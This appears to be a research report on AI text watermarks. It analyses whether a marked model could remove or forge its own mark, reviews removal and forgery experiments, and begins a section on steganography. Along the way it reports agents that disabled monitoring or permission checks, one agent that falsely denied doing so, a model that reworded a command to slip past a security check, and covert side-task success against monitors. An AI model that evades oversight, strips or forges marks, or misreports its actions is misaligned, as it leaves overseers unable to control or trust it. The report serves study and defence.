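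The same model was poor at setting its own probabilities. Anthropic asked it to take a particular action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. A model with precise control could give that action a probability of 1% and let random sampling determine when it acted, which would produce the action about 40 times in 4,000 attempts. In all three settings where the model had to find its own source of randomness, it never acted, and neither did any other model tested there. With zero cases in 4,000 attempts, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. When the prompt supplied randomness or a method for producing it, Mythos 5.1 did act, but less than 1% of the time.

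A model that cannot set one probability to 1% on request is unlikely to control thousands of word probabilities precisely. But a cruder change in wording might be enough to weaken a mark, and the test doesn't show whether a model could make one.

For software and settings, the evidence comes from attempts to bypass controls other than the watermark. In fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it checked while monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had created scripts to start other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic describes one such attempt, which a separate safeguard blocked. The agent could reach these controls because they were part of its own working environment, but the sampler that applies the watermark is outside that environment unless the agent works on the systems that serve the model.

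### Evidence on motive

Motive is the least supported of the four premises. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so.

OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task past a limit it should have respected, but that it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring.

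Neither explanation establishes a motive to tamper with a watermark. In the benign explanation, the agents weakened monitoring because they thought their instructions called for it. A watermark rarely conflicts with instructions in this way, because it blocks no commands, sends no alerts and leaves the answer as useful as before. An agent focused on finishing its task would therefore have no reason to tamper with it.

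A tendency to evade monitoring would be more relevant, but a model that evades software watching an agent's behaviour might not also evade a watermark, which indicates only where text came from. OpenAI is developing evaluations for this tendency, and the results could change this assessment.

Anthropic's monitoring supports the same conclusion. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, Fable 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken check. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands, and the model reworded a routine command so that the check would not recognise it. This is the closest parallel to watermark removal in the system card, because the model changed text to avoid automatic detection. But the check was blocking the model's task, and Anthropic concluded that such workarounds served the user's task, not an independent goal.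 Its monitoring found no long-term strategy of deception or of evading oversight.

A user's request is a more plausible motive, because a model asked for unmarked text has the same reason to help as with any other request. Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. That finding makes it easier to imagine the model removing a watermark on request, but Anthropic did not test whether it would.

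### Success without notice

To succeed, a model has to change the detector's result without attracting attention. If it can't use the detector, it would have to guess how many changes are enough, and larger changes are more likely to harm the text or be noticed.

Tests of covert behaviour measure whether a model can act without attracting attention. In SHADE-Arena, an agent receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and is told to finish both without making a second model, the monitor, suspicious. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 16 to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it could not. In LinuxArena, where the agent operates a real Linux machine, it succeeded in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the models stealthiest, so these figures show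 what a model can do when strongly encouraged.

The figures are most relevant to an agent that changes marking software, because a monitor can examine the actions involved in altering a configuration or a program. A shift in word choice involves no separate action, so it might escape a monitor more easily, but a test built around visible actions doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

OpenAI looked for reasoning concealed inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text in its GPT-6 Astra model, which is closer to hidden word choice. It has seen no evidence of this. It did find that models of this class could evade its monitors of written reasoning, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. A model's ability to evade a monitor and its inclination to do so therefore need separate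 tests.

### The search for a direct test

A direct test would give a marked model a reason to act on its own mark and then measure whether it did. Searches of the watermarking literature found no such test, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not list one. The searches did not cover the cards for later Claude models or for Gemini, which may describe one.

The way researchers usually frame the problem helps explain the gap. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a trusted provider that marks the text and an untrusted user who may try to evade detection. The model only generates the text. A watermark counts as robust if evading it takes the user about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. This standard does not easily apply to a model acting on its own output, because the model cannot produce the text without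 using itself.

An experiment to estimate D could give a model the same writing task in two conditions, telling it in one that its text was marked and in the other that it was not. Anthropic has used a similar design to test whether Claude favours its own work. It asked Claude to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, saying in one condition that Claude had written them and in the other that a different company's model had. The transcripts were the same, so any difference in the grades came from what Claude was told about their origin. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards transcripts attributed to Claude, by 0.1 points out of ten.

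Such an experiment would have to be large. If a model tampered with its mark once in 10,000 tasks, researchers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They would also have to consider whether the model suspected a test. Anthropic analysed internal activity and found cases in which the early snapshot apparently judged its environment to be fake, did not mention this, and took an unauthorised action anyway. A model that removed its mark when it thought its environment was fake might not do so in ordinary use.

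## Removing the mark

Removing a watermark means changing the text so that the detector no longer finds the watermark, without making the text worse. Replacing an essay with gibberish evades detection but ruins the essay, and fixing a typo usually leaves the watermark detectable.

The first condition also requires that the detector recognised the original. In *Chainwash*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) generated 1,605 marked passages of about 300 tokens each, and their detector flagged 87.9% of them before any rewriting. The other 194 or so would have passed as unmarked after any rewrite, even though it removed nothing. A fair removal rate therefore counts only texts that the detector flagged at the start. Likewise, an agent that writes a terse reply or a short function has not removed a mark, because such text never carried much of one.

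Quality is harder to define. An essay with different arguments may keep its quality if it would still earn the same grade, but a report of a test result keeps its quality only if it still gives the same result. The main theoretical work on removal uses the first standard, while most experiments measure how close the new text stays to the old.

### The impossibility result

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without clearly damaging the text. A weak watermark withstands only a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the attacker has no key, does not know which scheme the provider uses and has no other model as capable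 as the marked one.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. For a prompt x and a response y, the attacker can find a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1, and the score is reliable up to the level at which the marked model writes. The second is that the attacker has a source of small random changes that often leave quality intact, and that a long series of such changes can turn any good response into any other. If both hold, the attacker can reach a response y′ for which

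Pr(detector flags y′) ≈ ε and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

where ε is the detector's false alarm rate.

The argument is that a detector can flag only a small share of possible texts without falsely accusing too many people. Suppose a prompt has a million good responses and the false alarm rate is 1%. The detector can then flag only about 10,000 of them. After enough small changes, the marked response is as unrelated to the original as one picked at random from the million, so the detector has about a 1% chance of flagging it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the key, so keeping the key secret does not help.

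The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, as many mathematical questions do, but a sampler cannot watermark such an answer either. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking and removal both depend on having many equally good ways to respond.

### Objections to the result

The proof does not establish how long removal takes on real text. That depends on how quickly small changes break the connection with the original, and the theorem assumes this happens reasonably fast. In a companion article, *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) call their own implementation a proof of concept that works neither perfectly nor very efficiently. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the watermarking scheme.

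Real text may also fail the requirement that small changes connect all good responses. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) formally states that this connection must hold for every prompt and at every quality level above a minimum. Two good essays that defend opposite positions could easily violate this requirement, because the versions halfway between them would contradict themselves and an attacker who insists on quality would have to reject them. Removal would then no longer be guaranteed, but it might still succeed, since an attacker needs only one good unmarked response.

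A more practical objection is that the meaning can drift. In the theorem, the judge compares each version with the prompt, not with the original response, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker only needs another essay that would get the same grade. A student may not mind if the examples in an essay change. But if an agent's report of which tests failed changed to a different, equally plausible list, the report would be false. A judge that also checked the facts could prevent this, but fewer responses would then count as good, so the attacker would have fewer versions to move between.

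The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes. If 1% of the changes a judge accepts are harmful, a text that has gone through 100 accepted changes has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful change. Small errors like these are hard to avoid with the automatic judges that attackers use in practice.

Even with these objections, a strong watermark cannot be guaranteed in general. But they do make the theorem a poor guide to how much work removal takes or how good the resulting text will be, and only experiments can settle those questions.

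### What better models change

Edelman and colleagues expect progress in AI to favour the attacker. Judging a text is usually easier than writing it, so a model good enough to write a response should be good enough to grade one. Its grades should become more reliable as it improves. Better models can also suggest changes that fit the surrounding text, and neither improvement makes it easier for a provider to embed a mark.

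Edelman and colleagues point out that an attacker could even use the marked model as the judge without picking up its mark, because a grade or a yes-or-no answer has almost no room for a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues add a thought experiment about a model that can satisfy very demanding prompts. If a prompt imposed so many conditions that only one good response remained, no choice of wording would be left to carry a watermark. This is the only case in their paper where the marked model itself would produce unmarked text. They did not use the idea in their experiments, and they noted that the models of 2023 could not follow such conditions. The evidence on current models is indirect. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5.1 controls its wording well but its probabilities poorly.

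### Removal experiments

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2, an open model. The first was the standard green list, the second used a single green list for the whole text, and the third left the model's probabilities unchanged and used the key to select each token. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, then compared each altered text with the original. It gave +1 if it strongly preferred the altered version, -1 if it strongly preferred the original and 0 otherwise.

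| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with context | 6.24 | 1.63 | -0.088 |
| Single green list | 8.21 | 1.46 | -0.081 |
| Key selects the token | 3.54 | 0.75 | -0.068 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the cut-off for a false alarm rate of 5%. The loss of quality was small. A score of -0.088 means that GPT-4's strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the altered text by about nine per hundred comparisons. However, the averages cover only texts on which the attack succeeded, so they do not show how often it failed.

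The altered texts also kept a little of the mark, since their average z was 1.63 and unmarked text averages zero. If a detector pooled four green-list texts of similar length that each scored 1.63, the combined score would be about 3.3, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a thousand times. An attack that hides the mark in one passage may therefore fail to hide it across a collection of passages from the same source.

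Later experiments had another model rewrite the whole text instead of making a series of small changes. Ameen and colleagues tested this on text from LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in words in no fixed order instead of writing from left to right. The text carried a green-list watermark adapted to that way of writing. Four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rewrote each passage in five styles, up to five times in a row. The researchers ran the resulting 160,500 texts through the same detector.

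Before rewriting, the detector flagged 87.9% of the passages. After one rewrite, it flagged between 14% and 41%, depending on the rewriter and the style. After five rewrites, the average for each rewriter was in the low teens. The paper's abstract reports 4.86%, which matches the result for the most effective combination of rewriter and style, not the average. The detector would also flag about 5% of unmarked text at the cut-off the researchers used, so that combination had effectively removed the mark.

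The share of green tokens shows how much of the signal was left. By chance, the share would be 25% in this scheme. The last column shows an estimate, based on the z formula for the green list, of how long a text would have to be for the average surplus of green tokens to reach the 5% cut-off.

| Number of rewrites | Average share of green tokens | Surplus over chance | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
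| 0 | 37.4% | 12.4 points | about 30 |
| 1 | 28.2% | 3.2 points | about 500 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 1.9 points | about 1,400 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 1.7 points | about 1,800 |

The first rewrite removed 74% of the surplus, and the next four together removed only another 12 percentage points. The remaining surplus was too faint to detect in most 300-token passages, but it might be detectable in a long report if it persisted throughout the text.

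Ameen and colleagues measured quality by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Identical meanings score 1. Average similarity to the original was about 0.92 after one rewrite and 0.86 after five. The rewritten passages therefore probably stayed on the same subject and made much the same points, but they could still contain a changed figure or a lost "not", and no human readers checked them.

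The rewriting models in this experiment were not told that the text was marked, and nobody had tuned them against the detector. They were only asked to reword a passage, and the smallest model often did about as well as one almost five times larger. The results are therefore weak evidence about clever attackers, who might do better. They also come from one model and one watermark, which Ameen and colleagues ran at a weaker setting than its designers had used, so the exact rates may not apply to the marks that Anthropic or OpenAI use.

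In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) compared SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's mark, with a single green list and with a publicly detectable watermark, which embeds a digital signature that anyone can verify without a secret key. They used 100 prompts for each scheme and applied nine kinds of change to the generated text, from single-word edits to machine translation and automatic paraphrasing.

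The signature failed every time, whatever the change, because the detector must recover it from the exact tokens. That same strictness makes it hard to forge. The other two schemes appear much harder to remove, with highest removal rates of 23% for the single green list and 14% for SynthID-Text.

Those two rates are misleadingly low, because Ng and colleagues counted a removal only if the score fell below a cut-off, and much unmarked text does not score that low. For SynthID-Text, the cut-off was 0.5, which was also the median score of unmarked text, so a method that erased the mark completely would have succeeded only about half the time. Average scores are more informative. Marked SynthID text averaged 0.563 and unmarked text 0.501. After the nine kinds of change, the averages ranged from 0.510 to 0.544, so a single round of changes removed between about 30% and 85% of the difference between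 marked and unmarked text. On the single green list, the most effective change cut the average z from 8.43 to 0.93, too low for an ordinary detector to flag.

Ng and colleagues found that successful removal always reduced quality, but the size of the loss depends on how quality is measured. Swapping words for synonyms raised the number of grammatical errors in SynthID text from about 2 to 24 per passage. The paraphrasing method with the highest removal rate left almost no errors and made the text slightly easier to read, but similarity to the original fell by 13%. A teacher might accept that paraphrase as an equally good essay, but it might not suit someone who needed the original content.

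Ng and colleagues suggest that detectors could look for text that has both a borderline watermark score and signs of the damage that removal can cause. That would work against crude edits but would be less useful against a fluent paraphrase, and it could cast suspicion on people who write in a second language.

Some researchers have tried to make the mark more durable by tying it to the meaning of a passage instead of its exact words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) presents one such scheme. Among the schemes compared, it had the highest detection rate after translation and a competitive one after paraphrasing. It is still a weak watermark in the terms of the impossibility result, because it withstands particular transformations but not every attack. But people commonly translate and paraphrase text, so a mark that survived both would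 be much more useful than today's.

### When the marked model does the rewriting

Small open models can rewrite a passage well enough to hide a watermark, and a frontier model certainly can too. But the rewriters in Ameen and colleagues' experiment did not watermark their output, whereas an essay that Claude rewrites carries a new watermark.

Rewriting the text repeatedly with a marked model would not help. In Ameen and colleagues' experiment, the signal shrank because each rewrite replaced marked words with unmarked ones. A marked model would instead add a fresh signal with each rewrite, so the text should be about as detectable as any new text of that length and kind. The new mark might be somewhat weaker if the rewrite had to stay very close to the source, since the model would have fewer open choices. If the model copied the source exactly, it would make no new choices, but the copied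 words would keep the old mark. These conclusions follow from how the sampler works, and none of the three experiments tested them.

The same applies to translation. Anthropic lists translation among the reasons why text from Claude may carry no detectable mark, but this holds only if someone other than Claude does the translating.

Removing the mark therefore requires a second writer, such as another model. If that model adds another provider's watermark, that provider's detector could still show that an AI model worked on the text. Only an unmarked writer avoids leaving such a signal. Unmarked models are easy to find, since Ameen and colleagues ran four of them on consumer hardware.

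In a note on Claude's watermark, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka also says that rewriting the text to remove the mark requires a different, unmarked model and may make the text worse. Without the key, nobody can tell which words carry the signal, so a rewriter has to change many words that don't.

An AI agent's ability to remove the mark therefore depends mainly on whether it has access to an unmarked model. If it can use only its provider's models, it would keep producing marked text however well it paraphrased. It could remove the mark by sending its drafts to an unmarked model for rewriting, unless its operator blocks the transfer.

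### The removal tools of August 2026

Tools that promised to remove Claude's watermark appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, reported that American searches for such tools rose 60% in a week. By 19 August, more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the most popular tool. Its developer, who had built the first version in about five hours, supported labelling AI content but objected that a watermark can't show degrees of authorship, since it can mark text that a person wrote and Claude only edited.

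SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) noted on 13 August that nobody could verify the claims made for these popular tools, because Anthropic had not released its detector. Many of the tools only deleted metadata or hidden characters. That can strip a Content Credential from a file, but it can't affect the text watermark, which Anthropic says adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters.

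Accounts differ on whether the most popular tool could also rewrite text to disrupt the watermark's pattern. SC Media reported that the tool's developer admitted the rewriting function did not work yet. Six days later, Stanciuc said the tool did rewrite text this way, though with no guarantee that this removed the mark. The developer may have got the function working in between. Even then, users could not have told by reading the result whether the mark was gone.

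A proper check of a removal tool would use Anthropic's detector to show that the mark was present in the original text and absent from the rewritten one. Testing only the rewritten text would prove little, since the original might never have carried a clear mark. The check would also require comparing the quality of the two texts. Independent researchers can now apply for access to the detector, so such a test is possible, but most buyers of a removal tool still could not run one. Wider access would let more buyers test these tools, but it would also let attackers keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark.

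The legal scholar Lilian Edwards writes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that the tools did not put Anthropic in breach of European law. She explains that the AI Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, given the limits of each type of content and the state of the art. Under the advisory code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories should plan for plausible attacks and keep their threat assessments up to date, but their marks need not be impossible to remove.

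Edwards also concludes that the duty to mark falls on providers of AI systems, not on developers who only publish a removal tool. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to bypass its protective measures, a ban that might cover removing the watermark, but Edwards doubts that the company would sue. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026) relays a comment to Business Insider that a removal tool's provider may have to mark the new text under EU law if the tool uses AI to regenerate it. A commercial tool that complied would replace Claude's watermark with its own.

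## Forging the mark on other text

A watermark can lead people to blame a model for something it did not write, and this can happen in three ways. A forger can learn enough about the mark to write new text that the detector attributes to the model, which technical papers call spoofing. An editor can change the message of a passage the model wrote while leaving most of the marked words in place. A person can also ask the model to translate or polish their own writing, so that the result carries a genuine mark although the claims are the person's.

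Only forgery requires anyone to learn the mark, because in the other two cases the provider's own sampler put it there. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example of altered text in which a few edits turn a model's glowing praise into harsh criticism. The detector's score fell only from 0.95 to 0.85, and to 0.92 when the edits were limited to the second half of the text.

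Honest use of a watermarked model can mislead a reader as badly as forgery, even when the detector is right. When Claude translates a customer's letter of complaint, the translation carries the watermark, but the accusations are still the customer's. Anyone who wants Claude's mark on their own opinions can get it by asking Claude to reword them. Forgery therefore matters mainly when the marked model would refuse to write the text or the forger cannot use the model.

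### Learning a mark from its text

In an early study, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn another model's watermark by imitation. One method trained a copy of Llama 2 on 640,000 passages written by a watermarked version of the same model. A second used the watermarked model's word probabilities, which an outsider normally cannot see. Both methods reproduced the watermarks that alter word choice most strongly, with median p-values below 0.0001, but reproduced subtler ones only weakly. Further training on ordinary text could remove the learned watermark.

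In 2024 a team at ETH Zürich tried a more direct approach, which it called watermark stealing. The team used a watermarked model's answers to estimate which words the key favours after which phrases, then generated new text that used those words more often. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported a success rate of roughly 80%. The attacks targeted green-list watermarks, and a forgery counted only if GPT-4 rated the text highly and a detector set to one false alarm in a thousand identified it as watermarked.

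Other studies of the same method have reported very different success rates. Carmona and colleagues got 90 to 94% of its forgeries past a green-list detector at a looser setting of one false alarm in 20. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported 10 to 42% at a nominal rate of one false alarm in 100. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method against four versions of the green list and reported 0 to 1%. These studies used different models, thresholds and amounts of training text, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a scheme resists forgery.

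Li and colleagues had much more success with a newer method, De-Mark, which passed the detector 98 to 100% of the time. An automatic grader found the text adequate in 47 to 64% of cases, so a large share of the forgeries might have looked odd to a reader. Their version of De-Mark used the marked model's scores for candidate words, which a provider can withhold. Withholding them may not help much, because a version that An and colleagues tested without the scores still passed 82 to 96% of the time.

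An outsider who has neither the key nor the detector can thus forge green-list marks that depend on few preceding tokens. However, Anthropic and Google use versions of SynthID-Text, and the studies disagree about how vulnerable it is to forgery.

### The disagreement over SynthID-Text

The ETH Zürich group applied its own method to SynthID-Text soon after Google released the code. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, started with a green list that depends on three preceding tokens and added SynthID-Text's features one at a time. With the green list alone, 82% of forgeries succeeded. Adding a fourth preceding token cut this to 15%, adding the tournament cut it to 9%, and leaving out the mark when a context recurs cut it to 4%. The success rate rose back to 15% when the forger had three times as much marked text to learn from. It fell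 to 5% with a different SynthID-Text detector, which also learns what the marked model's writing looks like.

An and colleagues instead trained small Llama models to imitate a watermarked model, then strengthened the pattern the small models had picked up. The resulting texts passed as SynthID-marked 84 to 89% of the time in creative writing, but only 6 to 13% of the time in book reports.

Carmona and colleagues tried three forging methods: counting favoured words after each phrase, the ETH method, and a trained imitator. The best of the three passed about 7% of the time, averaged over the two models they attacked, against a false alarm rate of 5%.

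The last column of the table shows how often text with no forged mark would pass, which is the baseline each success rate has to exceed.

| Study | Marked texts the forger learned from | Forgeries that passed | Unforged text that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues, smaller sample | 30,000 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Jovanović and colleagues, larger sample | 90,000 | 15% | 0.1% |
| An and colleagues, creative writing | about 10,000 | 84–89% | 6–15% |
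| An and colleagues, book reports | about 10,000 | 6–13% | 7–9% |
| Carmona and colleagues | 200 to 12,000 | 5–9% | about 5% |

The 4% in the first row is a better result for the forger than Carmona and colleagues' 5 to 9%, because it is 40 times the rate for ordinary text, while theirs is close to chance. Their highest figure, 9% of 600 texts, is 54 acceptances. Chance alone would give 30, plus or minus about ten. That forger may have learned a little about the key, or its ordinary style may set off the detector slightly more often than chance.

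These two studies are compatible. The ETH forger learned from far more text, and its forgeries averaged 450 tokens, compared with 200 in Carmona and colleagues' study. A detector can miss a faint imitation of the watermark in a short passage but pick it up in a longer one. Carmona and colleagues write that the marks providers deploy "cannot be forged", which goes further than the evidence. Forging SynthID-Text at its published settings appears to be unreliable and to require a lot of text to learn from, though it becomes more reliable with more of that text.

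An and colleagues' result is harder to explain. Even without their strengthening step, 38 to 43% of their imitators' creative writing passed, whereas Carmona and colleagues got 5 to 9% from an imitator trained on a similar number of texts. The difference may come from the number of preceding tokens the mark uses, which the main text of *DITTO* does not give for its SynthID mark. Pan and colleagues found that a model trained on SynthID-Text's output learned the pattern strongly when the mark used few preceding tokens. That could explain the creative writing result, but not the failure on book reports.

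Repetition is another possible explanation. When the target was the three-billion-parameter Llama model, the forged creative writing had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 6.3 for the genuine marked text. An and colleagues interpret the lower perplexity as a sign that the forgeries read more naturally. But Gu and colleagues point out that repetitive text also has low perplexity, and a forger that keeps repeating a few phrases needs to learn the key's preferences only for those phrases. An and colleagues did not measure repetition, so this explanation is untested.

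It is also unknown whether the deployed marks would resist forgery. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are not public. Nemecek and colleagues say that vendors report using the unbiased configuration, but these results also depend on the number of preceding tokens and the detector's threshold, which remain unknown.

### Forgery with little training data

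SynthID-Text and similar schemes change how each token is drawn from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves, and some researchers had thought this alone protected against forgery. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *RLSpoofer*, tested that assumption with a reinforcement-learning method that needs only 100 pairs of texts, each an unmarked passage and a marked model's rewrite of it. Against PF-Watermark, their main target of this type, a four-billion-parameter model rewrote other people's passages so that 62% both kept their meaning and passed as marked. Older methods, some with 10,000 training examples, never got above 9%. SynthID-Text was not among the six schemes in the study.

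The 62% success rate depends heavily on the set-up. When Huang and colleagues doubled the training pairs to 200, the rate fell to 25%. A forging model twice as large reached only 30% in the same set-up. They attribute this to the larger model's skill at rewriting, which erased the pattern it was supposed to learn from. The larger model was the worse forger until the researchers used a smaller model to guide its training.

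Another of their results casts doubt on what the forgers learned. A forger trained only on SWEET, a green-list mark, passed the PF-Watermark detector 47% of the time, although knowing one key should not help against an unrelated one. Some of these texts may have passed because of a general feature such as repetition, or because the test software generates related keys for different schemes.

Carmona and colleagues included a control for this problem. They tested their counting forger with the word list it had learned and, separately, with a random list, and credited it only with the difference between the results. On SynthID-Text, the two lists did equally well on one model and almost equally well on the other. On a watermark with a single fixed list, 43% of the texts forged with the random list passed as watermarked on one model, so they discarded that result. Studies without such a control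 may overstate how much a forger has learned about the watermark.

### Why resistance to forgery costs durability

The feature that protects SynthID-Text from forgery also makes it easier to remove. Runs of four tokens recur too rarely for a forger to learn much from them, but the detector needs all four, plus the token that follows, to recover the evidence at a single position. If a paraphrase leaves each token in place with probability r, independently of the others, and the mark depends on h preceding tokens, the share of positions that keep their evidence is

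r^(h + 1)

If a light paraphrase keeps 80% of the tokens and changes the rest independently of one another, the evidence survives at 80% of positions for a mark with a fixed word list (h = 0), 64% for a mark that depends on one preceding token, and 33% for a mark that depends on four. Real paraphrases change words in clusters, so the loss is usually smaller for the same number of edits, but the three marks stay in the same order.

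Carmona and colleagues measured both weaknesses on the same two models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. Their measure of durability starts from the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random marked text above a random unmarked one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a guess. The share of signal lost is

1 - (AUROC after - 0.5) / (AUROC before - 0.5)

so a loss of 66% would bring a perfect detector down to 0.67. The table gives the best forgery and the most damaging edit for each mark, with OPT first and Mistral second.

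| Watermark | The favoured words depend on | Forgeries that passed | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single green list | Nothing | 100%, 100% | 15%, 18% |
| Green list | One preceding token | 94%, 90% | 37%, 41% |
| Green list | Several preceding tokens | 5%, 7% | 93%, 80% |
| SynthID-Text | Several preceding tokens | 6%, 9% | 66%, 68% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33%, 56% | 53%, 60% |

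Jovanović and colleagues independently found the same pattern. An off-the-shelf paraphraser removed the SynthID-Text watermark in more than 90% of attempts, but it removed two green-list watermarks in only 2% and 26% of attempts.

Giving up protection against either forgery or removal does not guarantee protection against the other. SemStamp, which ties its mark to the meaning of whole sentences, let through at least 96% of forgeries, and a superficial edit removed its entire signal.

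KeyedLex is Carmona and colleagues' own proposal. It changes its word list with each sentence, based on the mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes in the previous sentence. Its detector tries every list, so it doesn't need that previous sentence to be intact. They rank marks by the worse of the two columns, the share of forgeries that succeed and the share of signal lost, and KeyedLex comes first. But a provider need not weigh the two equally. One mainly concerned about false accusations would have good reason to prefer SynthID-Text, since between a third and more than half of the forgeries against KeyedLex succeeded.

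### Traces that forgers leave

A forgery that passes the watermark detector may still differ from genuine marked text. A forger knows which words the key favors after phrases that were common in its training text, but not after rare ones, while the real sampler applies the key equally well after both. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for such differences.

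Jovanović and colleagues ran the tests on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text with the stealing method. The tests raised false alarms at about the rate they were set to and detected forgeries well, much as they had for other marks. Their power depends on the total length of the text, so they suit a long forged report, or many messages that an investigator knows belong together, better than a single forged email. Jovanović and colleagues list as an open question whether the tests would catch a trained imitator, such as An and colleagues', on SynthID-Text. A forger that also learned the watermark's preferences after rare phrases would leave less evidence for the tests to detect.

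These tests cannot help with altered or translated text. There the real key produced the pattern, so there is no imperfect imitation to detect.

### Marks that reveal tampering

An ordinary watermark is designed to survive edits, so it does not reliably show whether text has been altered. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts two marks into every token. The first depends only on the preceding token and survives most edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word disrupts it from that point on. If the detector finds both marks, the text is intact. If it finds only the first, someone has changed the text since the model wrote it.

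Feng and colleagues altered marked passages either by swapping random words or by having an open model, gpt-oss-20b, reverse the sentiment with a limited number of word changes. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the paired marks flagged 89.5 to 100% of the altered texts, while four ordinary watermarks, including SynthID-Text with one preceding token, flagged at most 23.1%. Adding the fragile mark reduces durability somewhat. With the two marks weighted equally, the detector still recognised 79 to 82% of texts after a paraphrase, compared with 85 to 91% for SynthID-Text. Giving the durable mark more weight recovered most of the difference.

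An earlier scheme, Bileve, used a digital signature for the same purpose. In Feng and colleagues' tests, its verification failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts, because splitting finished text back into tokens does not always reproduce the tokens the model chose. Their own fragile mark avoids this problem because its verification uses the characters a reader sees.

The paired marks can miss alterations near the end of a text, such as a reversed conclusion in the last sentence. If the first changed token in a 300-token passage is the 271st, nine tenths of the fragile evidence is still intact, and the text may pass as untouched. The marks also don't distinguish malicious edits from harmless corrections, since correcting one misspelt name near the start would disrupt the fragile mark as thoroughly as inserting a lie. And they don't help the customer whose complaint Claude translated, because that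 translation is unaltered.

Feng and colleagues also argue that the paired marks would expose forgeries, because a forger could learn the durable mark but would struggle to learn the fragile one. They did not test this. If they are right, the detector would classify a forgery as text that the model wrote and someone later changed, so it would still wrongly attribute the original text to the model.

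### From trained forgers to a deployed model

In all these experiments, researchers chose the target, collected the marked text and built the forger, usually by training a small open model. An experiment to show that a deployed model could forge a mark by itself would have to leave that work to the model. A chat model would have to produce the pattern from the marked text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. An agent with programming tools could instead try to train a forger. Lack of computing power might not stop it, since Huang and colleagues' largest reported run took an hour and a half on four graphics cards, but it would need permission to use such hardware and would leave a record of using it.

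The experiment would also need the real detector, because no published forgery has been tested against Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It would have to check for a second mark too, because a text in which Claude imitated OpenAI's pattern should also carry Claude's own mark, unless the agent had an unmarked model write it.

Altering genuine text is much easier. Feng and colleagues instructed an open model to reverse the sentiment of marked passages, and it did so with no training in forgery and no knowledge of the key. An agent that handles another system's reports could make the same kind of change. The researchers asked for every alteration, so evidence is still missing on whether a model would do this on its own initiative.

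To test whether an agent would alter someone else's text on its own initiative, researchers could give it a reason to shift blame, such as its own mistake in a shared project, without telling it to touch anyone else's text. To see whether the watermark mattered, they could compare how often the agent altered a colleague's report when it believed the report was watermarked and when it believed the report was not.

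## Using word choice to carry hidden messages

A watermark depends on a language model's freedom to choose between words that would do equally well, and that freedom can also be used to carry a hidden message. Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not suspect it is there. In text, the sender chooses among acceptable wordings by a rule that the intended reader knows, and everyone else sees a normal email or report.

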